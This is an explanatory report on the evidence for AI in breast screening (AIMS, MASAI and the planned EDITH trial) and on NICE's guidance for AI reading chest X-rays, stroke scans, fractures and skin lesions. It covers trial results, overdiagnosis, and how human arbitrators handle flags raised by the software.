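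The human reader and the tool together flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that two human readers had flagged. Using the tool would therefore find more cancers overall, but some women whose cancer is caught now would get a false all-clear. The simulation did not include arbitration, where arbitrators might reject some of the tool's correct flags. Warren and colleagues studied that step separately.

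AIMS has other limits. It excluded women with breast implants. It also replaced most women who had no later screen, because the researchers could not confirm that they were cancer-free. This makes the outcomes more reliable, but it may exclude people who struggle to attend regularly. The study also used old images. When the team ran the tool silently on new mammograms at two London services, it flagged far more women than planned, and changing its operating point corrected this at only one service.

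### Why the sensitivity figures look so low

The first reader's sensitivity was 43.7%, and Warren and colleagues measured 48% for two readers. Both figures are low because the 39-month follow-up includes cancers found after the original screen.

Many next-round cancers were probably too small to see three years earlier, and some may not have existed yet. Researchers cannot reliably separate these from cancers that a reader overlooked, so in AIMS they counted them all. Even a reader who flagged exactly the cancers that the services found would score only 44% (876 of 2,001).

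The sensitivity of Google's tool, on the same images and at the same operating point, depends heavily on which cancers count:

| Cancers counted | Number | Tool's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 876 | 91% |
| The same, plus interval cancers | 1,212 | about 73% |
| The same, plus next-round cancers | 2,001 | 54% |

(The middle figure follows from the other results in the paper.)

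None of these is the single correct figure. Counting only cancers found at the original screen favours the existing service, because it leaves out the cancers that the service missed. A tool can then match the human readers but cannot outperform them. Long follow-up gives a tool credit for finding cancers that people missed, but both the tool and the human readers score low. Comparing the two is therefore more informative than looking at either score alone.

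The same pattern appears in Norway. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newer version of one AI model gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore improved the model on cancers the programme was already finding, but not on those it was missing. A hospital that saw only the figures for screen-detected cancers could easily overestimate the benefit of the new version.

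### MASAI: a randomised trial in Sweden

MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and only 172 women opted out. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. After the women had their mammograms, a computer randomly assigned half to standard double reading and half to reading with AI. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not. The radiologists rolled a dice before each session to decide which group's images to read.

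In the AI group, reading went as follows:

1. The AI tool, Transpara from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above the tool also marked suspicious areas, but their instructions were to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading.
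4. The tool labelled roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. Either group's radiologists could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together.

Radiologists often overrode the tool, recalling only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that the final decision should stay with radiologists, because recalling every woman the tool flagged would have produced far more false alarms.

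The researchers published the results on detection and workload first. They could report the main result, on interval cancers, only after following every woman for two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported it in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
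| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The fall in workload is large and hardly in doubt, because most examinations were read by only one radiologist. However, workload was measured in readings, not hours. Consensus meetings were about as common in both groups. The rise in detection is also convincing, with a confidence interval of 9% to 51% more cancers.

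### What MASAI's interval cancer result establishes

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. If one radiologist with AI were missing cancers that two radiologists would have caught, many of them should be diagnosed later as interval cancers.

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, a 12% lower rate with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, including no difference.

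The researchers had decided in advance that AI would be non-inferior if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin. On the Swedish figures, a 20% increase would have meant about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. MASAI's results make an increase that large unlikely, which is reassuring about cutting the number of human readings almost in half.

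The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval is not entirely below 1. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000, with an interval from 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer. Some publicity went further than the data, including ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which presented the 12% as an actual reduction in later diagnoses.

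The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). However, Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively, and the numbers are small.

The increase in sensitivity with AI is statistically significant. The researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Most of the increase comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If some of the extra cancers were harmless, they would raise sensitivity just as much as dangerous ones.

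MASAI also tested a combination of a risk score, marks on the image and a rule about who reads which mammograms, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. It did not test software that replaces the second reader, which is one of the two arrangements in EDITH.

### How Swedish screening differs from the NHS

Sweden invites women from 40 to 74, so about 38% of the women in MASAI were under 50 and too young for routine NHS invitations. Sweden also screens every 18 to 24 months, while the NHS screens every three years. In AIMS about 2.9 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 in MASAI's control group over two years. The longer gap could make early detection by AI more valuable in the UK, but it also makes a wrong all-clear more dangerous, because a missed cancer has longer to grow before the next mammogram.

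Swedish radiologists also recalled only about 2% of women without AI, roughly half the NHS rate. Readers who recall so few women may leave more cancers for the software to find. MASAI had only 16 readers, all radiologists, whereas specially trained radiographers also read mammograms for the NHS. The trial used one brand of AI and one brand of mammography machine.

Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is reasonable for regions that screen in the same way as the trial did. The result gives the NHS a strong reason to run its own trial before adopting AI.

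### EDITH: the NHS trial

EDITH should answer the question that MASAI leaves open for the UK. Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier*. The trial is planned to include 660,000 women in three groups of about 220,000, six times as many women as in MASAI.

Before the trial began, the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) stated that the technology lets one specialist do the work of two "safely and efficiently". Phil Whitaker, a doctor, objected in *AI in breast cancer screening may do more harm than good* (2025) that if this were already known, there would be no point in a trial. He is right that the wording presents the claim as established, but only the trial can show whether it is true of NHS screening.

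#### The three groups

Each centre uses all three pathways, with clinic days assigned to them at random, so EDITH compares women at the same centre, with the same staff and machines. A centre with unusually good readers therefore cannot bias the result towards one pathway. The women do not know which group they are in.

| Step | Control | AI as second reader | AI triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person reads the mammograms | One person reads the mammograms | AI scores the likelihood of cancer |
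| 2 | A second person reads them | AI reads them | One person reads if the score is low, two if it is high; they know the AI result |
| 3 | Disagreements go to human arbitration | Disagreements between the person and the AI go to human arbitration | Disagreements go to human arbitration, and very high scores always do |
| 4 | The service recalls the woman or returns her to routine screening | Same | Same |

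EDITH's triage group resembles MASAI, but a very high score leads to arbitration instead of an instruction to recall. NHS England reports that the researchers tested four AI systems for accuracy before the trial.

Each centre that joins has a short setting-up period so that staff can check the system and get used to it, according to the University of Warwick's information sheet for participants. During this period, two people read each mammogram as usual, but the software may also analyse it, and the readers may take its result into account.

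If the software cannot read a woman's mammograms, two people read them, whichever group she is in. The researchers still count her in her original group, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. The results therefore show what the NHS would gain from adopting the pathway for everyone, including women whose mammograms the software cannot read.

#### What would count as success

The trial's two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will compare each AI group separately with the control group.

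The researchers based their detection target of 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women on the MASAI trial, according to the ISRCTN entry. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that MASAI's interim analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The researchers agreed the recall margin of 2 extra women per 1,000 after consulting patient and public representatives.

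Meeting both targets will be hard. Fewer than one in five women whom the NHS recalls has cancer, so at the present rate finding 1 extra cancer would take more than 5 extra recalls. To find it with only 2, the AI pathway must either select its extra recalls much more carefully or avoid recalling some women who would be recalled now. This is possible, since MASAI found 76 extra cancers with 83 extra recalls.

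The trial's size also limits what it can prove. With 220,000 women per group and a recall rate near 4%, the margin of error on the difference in recalls is about 1.2 per 1,000, and somewhat larger once the analysis accounts for women being grouped by clinic day. An observed increase of 0.5 per 1,000 would probably be enough to show non-inferiority. An increase of 1.5 per 1,000, as in MASAI, would be below the limit of 2 per 1,000 but too close to it for a firm conclusion.

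Researchers who test for superiority usually check whether the difference is greater than zero. The detection test described in the registry entry instead checks whether the difference is at least 1 per 1,000. Taken literally, that would require an observed increase of about 1.5 per 1,000, because the margin of error on detection is about 0.5. A smaller increase could be real and still fail the test, so the analysis should report the size of the effect with its confidence interval as well as the test result.

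#### Other outcomes and dates

The researchers will also record:

- interval cancers within three years, and cancers at the next screening round
- the size, type and grade of the cancers
- how many cases go to arbitration, how much reading staff do and how often the AI fails
- how readers behave, including the effects of experience and time spent on the task
- results by age, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and breast density
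- how many women opt out and why
- costs and cost-effectiveness

Towards the end of the trial, researchers will run the competing AI tools on its stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of mammography machine. The trial's outcomes do not include deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years to measure.

The registry entry listed planned recruitment dates of May 2026 for the first woman and November 2028 for the last. Recruitment started more than six months late, and NHS England now says it will take place over the next three years, which would take it to late 2029. The first main analysis will come at the end of the trial, before the interval cancer results are complete. Those results need at least three more years of follow-up, so they are unlikely before 2032 on the current schedule.

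The UK National Screening Committee may therefore have to decide using only the results on detection and recall, or wait several years to learn whether AI reduces the number of cancers that screening misses. It could recommend one of the pathways earlier because MASAI's interval cancer result was reassuring, but that result comes from a programme with a shorter gap between screens than the UK's.

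### Overdiagnosis

A higher detection rate is good for women only if finding the extra cancers earlier helps them. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that the woman would die of something else before they caused symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false alarm because the biopsy correctly shows cancer. The woman may then have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for a disease that would not have harmed her.

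Doctors cannot tell which women are overdiagnosed, so they offer treatment to nearly everyone they diagnose. Researchers can only estimate the number of overdiagnosed women, by comparing how many cancers appear over many years in groups with more and less screening. Whitaker estimates that among 1,000 women screened for a decade, three are overdiagnosed for every one who avoids dying of breast cancer. He also argues that better treatment has since cancelled out the benefit of screening, but this is a minority view. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* cites an international analysis in which organised screening reduced breast cancer deaths by about 20–30%, and notes that researchers still disagree about the extent of overdiagnosis.

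AI could make overdiagnosis more common if it is especially good at finding slow-growing disease. Of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. In situ disease is a particular concern because some of it never becomes invasive, but the grades in MASAI were fairly reassuring. Of the 21 extra cases of the main in situ type, 12 were high grade, which is likely to progress, 9 were intermediate and none was low grade.

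The results for invasive cancers were more mixed. The AI group had 10 more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type worth catching early. But the largest increase was in grade 1 tumours, which grow the slowest, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group. Hernström and colleagues conclude that AI helps to find clinically relevant cancer early. That is probably right for many of the women, but the figures do not rule out some overdiagnosis among the rest.

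AIMS does not resolve the question of overdiagnosis either. Kelly and colleagues classed 93% of the extra cancers in their simulation as higher risk, but their definition includes every invasive cancer, even a small grade 1 tumour. If the tool flagged a harmless cancer that nobody ever diagnosed, a retrospective study would count it as a false alarm, so such a study cannot measure how much new overdiagnosis a tool would cause.

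A better test is to compare the total number of cancers found in each randomised group over time. In MASAI, the AI group had 65 more cancers than the control group after two years, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers. If AI had only brought diagnoses forward, the control group should catch up at later screens as its cancers become visible. If the gap never closes, the remaining difference suggests overdiagnosis. EDITH's researchers plan to count cancers at the next screening round, which will show how far any gap between the trial's groups has closed after three years, though slow-growing tumours may take longer to appear.

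## What has NICE concluded about AI for X-rays, stroke scans and skin lesions?

NICE allows the NHS to use certain AI tools for stroke scans, fractures and skin lesions while the manufacturers collect more evidence. For chest X-rays, it recommends AI only in research. The guidance is not binding, and many hospitals already use AI for chest X-rays.

| Use | Guidance | Tools | Verdict | Human review |
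|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer | September 2023 | 13 products, including qXR and Annalise CXR | Research only | Every X-ray |
| CT brain scans for suspected stroke | January 2024, updated May 2024 | e-Stroke, RapidAI, Viz | Use while evidence is gathered | Every scan |
| Fractures on X-rays in urgent care | January 2025 | TechCare Alert, Rayvolve, BoneView, RBfracture | Use for two years while evidence is gathered | Every X-ray |
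| Suspected skin cancer | May 2025, updated March 2026 | DERM | Use for three years while evidence is gathered | People with black or brown skin; optional for others |

### Chest X-rays

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) covers adults whose GP has sent them for an X-ray. Without AI, a radiologist or reporting radiographer reads the image. NICE assessed 14 tools, one of which, Red dot, has since left the UK market. Hospitals already using one of the others may continue if they evaluate it and a clinician reviews every X-ray, but they should not pay for it from core NHS funds.

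The committee had little evidence. Its outside reviewers found no studies for 10 of the 14 tools. The 11 studies of the other four all used stored images, and only one clearly drew its patients from GP referrals. Few patients referred by GPs have lung cancer, whereas hospital inpatients are more often ill, with advanced disease that is easier to see. Software that performs well on inpatients may therefore do worse on GP patients.

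Only two studies measured how well a tool detected lung cancer itself. Both tested Red dot, and one found a significant rise in sensitivity. No study measured the time to a CT scan or a diagnosis, and none suggested that clinicians read X-rays faster with AI. NICE was concerned that false alarms would send healthy people for CT scans and lengthen the queue for everyone else.

The committee considered identifying normal X-rays the most promising use. In one study, 97% of the X-rays that software cleared were free of abnormalities, compared with 94% of those that clinicians cleared. But a clinician who sees that the software has labelled an X-ray normal may look at it less carefully. Clinical experts also told the committee that trainee radiologists must reach a minimum standard before they report chest X-rays, and that no such benchmark exists for software.

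### LungIMPACT: faster reports but no faster diagnosis

NICE expected useful evidence from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English trusts whose results appeared in March 2026. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested. The qXR software assessed all of them, and clinicians could always see its marks. On randomly chosen days, the software also alerted the radiology department to X-rays it classed as abnormal, so that staff could report those first. The trial therefore tested only the effect of reordering the queue and did not compare reading with and without AI.

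| Median time from X-ray to | With AI prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients did not have their CT scans sooner. Many of those scans were unrelated to the original X-ray. Among scans done within 14 days, which were more likely to result from the X-ray, the median wait was 8 days in both groups. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

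The delay probably comes later in the pathway. In April 2025, the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days, so saving half a day on the report makes little difference. In an earlier study by members of the same team, having a radiographer report the X-ray immediately, with the option of sending the patient for a CT scan the same day, cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise GP X-rays. The results for CT scans support this well. The results for diagnosis are less precise because only 558 people had lung cancer. The confidence interval for diagnosis runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, so prioritisation might still bring diagnosis forward by about a week.

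Clinicians and the software disagreed on 28,261 of the trial's X-rays, or 30%. Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 81%. Of the remaining 4,994, they thought 1,231 needed a CT scan for suspected lung cancer or a nodule, a small spot on the lung that may or may not be cancer. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750 actionable cases, which matches these figures only if it includes the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.) About four in five of the software's nodule flags on the reviewed X-rays were false alarms. That overstates its usual error rate, because the review left out X-rays on which the clinician and the software agreed.

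Some of the flags that clinicians dismissed may have been correct. In 53 people with lung cancer, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal but the clinician reported it as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. However, the software may have marked something other than the cancer, and the researchers know of only a few definite errors by clinicians. In another 22 people with cancer, the clinician reported an abnormality on an X-ray that the software classed as normal.

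Less rigorous studies have given more favourable results. In a Scottish evaluation that Woznitza and colleagues describe, the average time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days after a hospital introduced AI. But the hospital had also added a radiologist and support staff, and the cost rose by £3.59 per X-ray. The Scottish Health Technologies Group (SHTG, 2024) likewise judged the benefit inconclusive and found that AI added costs in NHS Grampian.

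### The NHS AI Diagnostic Fund

The government announced the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund in June 2023, three months before NICE recommended chest X-ray AI only for research. Despite the apparent conflict, NICE describes evaluations of the fund as a way to fill the gaps in its evidence. A human was involved in every clinical decision at the hospitals in the evaluation.

Installation was slow. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 51 staff interviews, 57 observations and 166 documents, found that 24 of the 66 trusts were using their tools by November 2024. *A third of hospital trusts not yet using AI tools* (Tanner, 2025) reported that 23 trusts still had no working system 18 months after they should have completed their contracts. *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG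 in Civil Service World, reported that by July 2026 the programme had reached 64 trusts and AI supported one in three chest X-rays in England.

Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) discusses the results from live use, which the evaluators published in March 2026. Where they could measure it, the software prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer. Hospitals were also more likely to report images of suspected cancer within 24 hours than less urgent images. But the number of people sent for follow-up rose at some trusts and fell at others, and the evaluators could not explain why. Outcomes were better at trusts without major shortages of CT capacity, which fits the likely explanation for LungIMPACT's result.

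The evaluators judged AI cost-effective because total costs were lower and health outcomes slightly better than in the period just before installation. But they called the health gain negligible, and some cost information was missing. Other changes at the hospitals between the two periods could also have affected the comparison.

Staff generally liked the tools and valued them as a second pair of eyes. The practical problems were mostly organisational:

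- Some hospitals moved clinicians or IT staff into project management, which took them from their usual work and sometimes delayed the launch.
- One supplier went bankrupt, and the hospital had to stop using its tool.
- Many trusts lacked the data to monitor what the software was doing, and the ability to do so had apparently not been a condition of funding.

The last problem limits how much NICE can learn from the programme. NICE last reviewed its chest X-ray guidance in February 2025, before the results of either LungIMPACT or the second phase of the evaluation.

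### Stroke scans

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024) initially allowed two products, Brainomix's e-Stroke and RapidAI. In May 2024, NICE added Viz, which by then had a high enough class of CE mark. Other tools, including Accipio and Aidoc, still needed more evidence, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

NICE found some evidence that patients had faster and better access to treatment after hospitals introduced the software, as PMLiVE's *NICE recommends two AI-powered software tools for stroke diagnosis in NHS* (2024) reports. Speed matters because brain tissue dies while an artery is blocked. A local hospital may also need to decide quickly whether to transfer the patient to a specialist centre. Better access to treatment is more relevant to patients than the software's accuracy on stored scans, but other improvements in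 the stroke service could have contributed to it.

The guidance largely endorsed what hospitals were already doing. When NICE did its analysis, 99 of England's 107 stroke units used some form of AI, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE backs two AIs for stroke diagnosis in NHS*. A fair comparison of units with and without it is now difficult because so few are left without it.

NICE requires a healthcare professional to review each scan and tells hospitals to keep their existing reporting procedures. Doctors at other stroke centres must be able to view the images remotely, so they can help with decisions.

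### Fractures

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) concerns urgent care, where the clinician who first looks at an X-ray is often not an imaging specialist. News Sniffer's *NHS in England given go-ahead for AI scans* reports that emergency staff miss up to 10% of fractures or diagnose them late, and that the software costs about £1 a scan.

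NICE allows hospitals to use TechCare Alert and Rayvolve for fracture detection in patients of any age, and BoneView and RBfracture in patients aged two and over. pharmaphorum's *AIs can be used for fracture detection, says NICE* reports that this permission lasts two years, so it would end in January 2027. NICE limited a fifth product to research.

The software could help most when staff are tired, distracted or working outside normal hours. NICE expects possible benefits to include fewer patients called back to hospital and fewer unnecessary referrals to fracture clinics, but the companies still have to show that these benefits occur. NICE's draft guidance asked for a radiologist, radiographer or other trained professional to review the X-rays (Lowden, 2024, *Using AI platforms to detect fractures given NICE approval*).

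### Skin lesions

In August 2024, NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research on DERM and a rival product, Moleanalyzer pro, before the NHS used them. Nine months later, the final guidance allowed hospitals to use DERM in teledermatology services, where specialists assess photographs of the skin. The guidance lets DERM discharge patients from the urgent cancer pathway without a clinician's review, except people with black or brown skin, for whom there is little data.

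NICE had two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists:

| Study and method | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-005: DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| DERM-005: dermatologists using photographs | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| DERM-003: DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| DERM-003: dermatologists seeing patients | 93.8% | 77.4% |

The committee found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. But neither study tested for equivalence, so DERM could still miss more. In DERM-005, the confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity ran from 85% to 98%.

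Specificity determines how much work the tool saves. The company's economic model uses a specificity of 42%, based on performance in live services. About 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, so 1,000 suitable lesions would include about 60 cancers. At a sensitivity of 95%, DERM would miss 3, and at a specificity of 42% it would correctly clear about 395 of the 940 other lesions. DERM cannot assess around a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway, such as those on nails or under hair.

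NICE's reviewers estimated that a clinician's review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would reduce the missed cancers in this example from 3 to about 1. But the review takes time that the tool is meant to save. At two trusts, second readers overturned 40–50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. DERM's sensitivity there was at least 96%, so most of the lesions the readers kept on the pathway must have been free of cancer.

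#### Objections to the draft

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* records the responses to the draft. The supplier, Skin Analytics, argued that the committee had overlooked the harm from existing delays. It said a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, another skin cancer, were in patients on non-urgent pathways. Reviewing photographs still takes a dermatologist's time, so the company argued that only software working alone could add capacity. NHS England also wanted NICE to allow the software to be used, with human review at first and national data collection.

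A clinician from a trust that had assessed more than 12,000 patients with DERM reported six missed cancers since April 2022. On the trust's other pathways, staff had noted 18 missed or delayed diagnoses in eight months. The clinician called this comparison anecdotal, and it lacks patient numbers for the other pathways. But it supports the general point that services know little about how many cancers their own doctors miss. A co-author of DERM-005 similarly objected that the draft was written as if current practice never missed a cancer.

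Other respondents were more cautious. The British Association of Dermatologists warned against proposing a model of care without thoroughly evaluating the whole patient pathway. A clinician six months into a trial of DERM thought biopsies had probably increased. When the tool rated a lesion as high risk and the clinician disagreed, it was hard to tell the patient that no treatment was necessary.

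NICE acknowledged the shortage of dermatologists but replied that the studies had not shown equivalence and that the effect on workload was uncertain. A patient whose lesion is not cancer may still need an appointment for another skin condition, so DERM could move some work from the urgent queue to the routine one.

#### Why NICE changed its verdict

A resolution panel then considered complaints that NICE had not followed its own process. Early-use assessments are supposed to weigh the likely benefits and risks of using a product while evidence is still being gathered, and to consider whether safeguards could make that use safe. The panel ruled that the committee had not applied this framework. It also concluded that DERM qualified for early use based on the committee's own findings. The committee had found no sign that DERM missed more cancers than specialists, and had found that it might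 halve referrals to dermatologists within the urgent pathway and that safeguards were available.

Skin Analytics must now show how DERM affects services and how accurate it is in people with black or brown skin. In March 2026, NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* downgraded a third requirement, a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of teledermatology, from essential to supporting evidence. This partly answers the objection that NICE was asking for research that already existed.

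The remaining evidence may be difficult to collect because the company must collect it, but hospitals hold the records of appointments and biopsies. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals they do not have to take part in further evidence collection unless they agree to, but NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that trusts collect data with the company. If the evidence is not collected, NICE may withdraw its recommendation.

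### Why the verdicts differ

Skin is the only one of the four uses in which NICE lets software clear some patients without a clinician's review. A missed melanoma can be fatal, so the harm from a missed diagnosis does not explain the pattern. Regulatory approval explains part of it, because DERM is authorised to work alone and NICE found that none of the chest X-ray tools it assessed were.

Who would read the image without AI matters more. A fracture tool assists emergency staff, and the later radiology report can correct its errors. A chest X-ray tool assists someone who already specialises in reading X-rays, so it has less room to improve accuracy, and usually no later routine reading would catch a mistake. In stroke care, the software can help non-specialists make an urgent decision. In dermatology, the alternative to AI may be a long wait for a specialist, so NICE had to weigh the cancers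 that DERM might miss against the harm from delay.

NICE also had different kinds of evidence for the three uses. For stroke, it had evidence suggesting better access to treatment. For skin, it had accuracy studies that compared DERM directly with dermatologists. For chest X-rays, it had neither patient outcomes nor reliable accuracy figures for GP patients, so the reasoning that reversed the skin verdict would not necessarily change the X-ray verdict. LungIMPACT has since weakened the case for using AI to decide which X-rays are read first. The trial could not show whether AI helps radiologists find more lung cancers on X-rays requested by GPs, because both groups had the software.

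## What happens when the clinician and the AI disagree?

In breast screening, human arbitrators usually reject a flag that only the software has raised. They are mostly right, because nearly all the women concerned are healthy. But they also reject flags for many of the cancers that AI might find earlier than people do. In the arbitration study by Warren and colleagues, these rejections removed almost all of the tool's advantage. In Aberdeen, senior readers took a second look at women flagged only by AI and found 11 extra cancers among 10,889 women.

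### Arbitration with AI as the second reader

The arbitration study is part of AIMS and covers 45,602 women screened at two London centres. The researchers compared two versions of each woman's screening. One used the recorded opinions of the original first and second readers, and the other replaced the second reader's opinion with the result from Google's tool. When a centre's rules required arbitration, a pair of readers reviewed the case afresh and decided whether to recall the woman. They did this for both versions, so the comparison uses new arbitration decisions throughout.

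Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers took part, and only one of them had used AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases with answers. Each pair looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous screening round before seeing the earlier readers' notes and the tool's boxes.

The two versions performed almost equally. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5% respectively. Both results were non-inferior within the study's 5-point margin. That margin is wide, but the sensitivity result did not depend on it, because the confidence interval runs from 0.7 points worse with AI to 3.2 points better. A difference of 0.7 points is about 5 of the 723 cancers.

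Screen reads fell by 46%, allowing for the women whose images the tool could not analyse, but arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283. They more than doubled, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. At the other centre, which already arbitrated every proposed recall, they rose by 22%.

Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read. On that assumption, the counts in their own table give a saving of only about a third at each centre. That is still large, but arbitration needs experienced staff, so an hour of it is not equivalent to an hour of first reading.

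### False recalls avoided and cancers lost

The figures below show the effect of arbitration in numbers of women, which are easier to understand than percentages. They follow from the sensitivity and specificity that Warren and colleagues report, with healthy women rounded to the nearest hundred. "Before" counts every woman either reader flagged.

| Women flagged | Two human readers: before | After arbitration | Human and AI: before | After arbitration |
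|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round cancer (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| No cancer (44,879) | 3,900 | 1,600 | 5,300 | 1,400 |

With AI as second reader, the pairs spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall, which raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. They also decided against recalling 117 women with cancer. Of these, 24 had a cancer that the service had found at the original screen, 32 had an interval cancer and 61 had a next-round cancer. The share of interval cancers flagged fell from 32.4% to 8.8%.

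That is about 33 false recalls avoided for each cancer lost. With two human readers, arbitration avoided some 2,300 false recalls and lost 56 cancers, or about 42 false recalls avoided for each cancer lost.

Before arbitration, the version with AI flagged 70 more women with cancer than the version without it. After arbitration the difference was 9 women, too few to distinguish from chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that using AI as the second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

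The service could not realistically have caught those cancers by dropping arbitration. It would have had to recall about 5,800 of the 45,602 women (13%), compared with about 1,800 recalled by the pairs. Assessment clinics could not absorb three times as many women, and over nine in ten of those recalled would have been healthy. The important question is whether the arbitrators could have rejected fewer correct flags without accepting many more incorrect ones.

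### Were the overrides mistakes?

The tool had flagged 93 of the 117 women with cancer whom the pairs decided not to recall, and only the first reader had flagged the other 24. In Google's own account, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) write that the pairs "mistakenly overruled" the AI in these cases. In hindsight, sending the women home was a mistake, but it is much less clear that the pairs should have decided differently on the images in front of them.

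One reason is that the tool was often right about the woman and wrong about the place. The researchers knew the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women:

- In 36, the tool had not marked the cancer at all, and its boxes were somewhere else.
- In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but also at least one spot where there was none.
- In 4 women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.

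A pair of readers who dismissed a box on normal tissue read that part of the image correctly. If they had recalled the woman, the clinic might have examined the wrong area. Stray boxes were also more common in the 93 cases, at 1.27 per woman compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer, and may have distracted the readers from a correct box.

The pairs' record on the tool's other flags is also informative. The numbers flagged for the three cancer groups are approximate, because they come from percentages in the paper:

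| Women flagged by the tool | Number | Overruled by the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |
| Interval cancer | about 37 | 28 (76%) |
| Next-round cancer | about 68 | 52 (76%) |
| Cancer found at the original screen | about 332 | 13 (4%) |

The pairs accepted nearly all the software's flags on cancers that people had found at the time, partly because the first reader had usually flagged those too. But they rejected flags on future cancers about as often as they rejected false alarms. They could not tell the two apart, and many of the future cancers had probably left little for a person to see.

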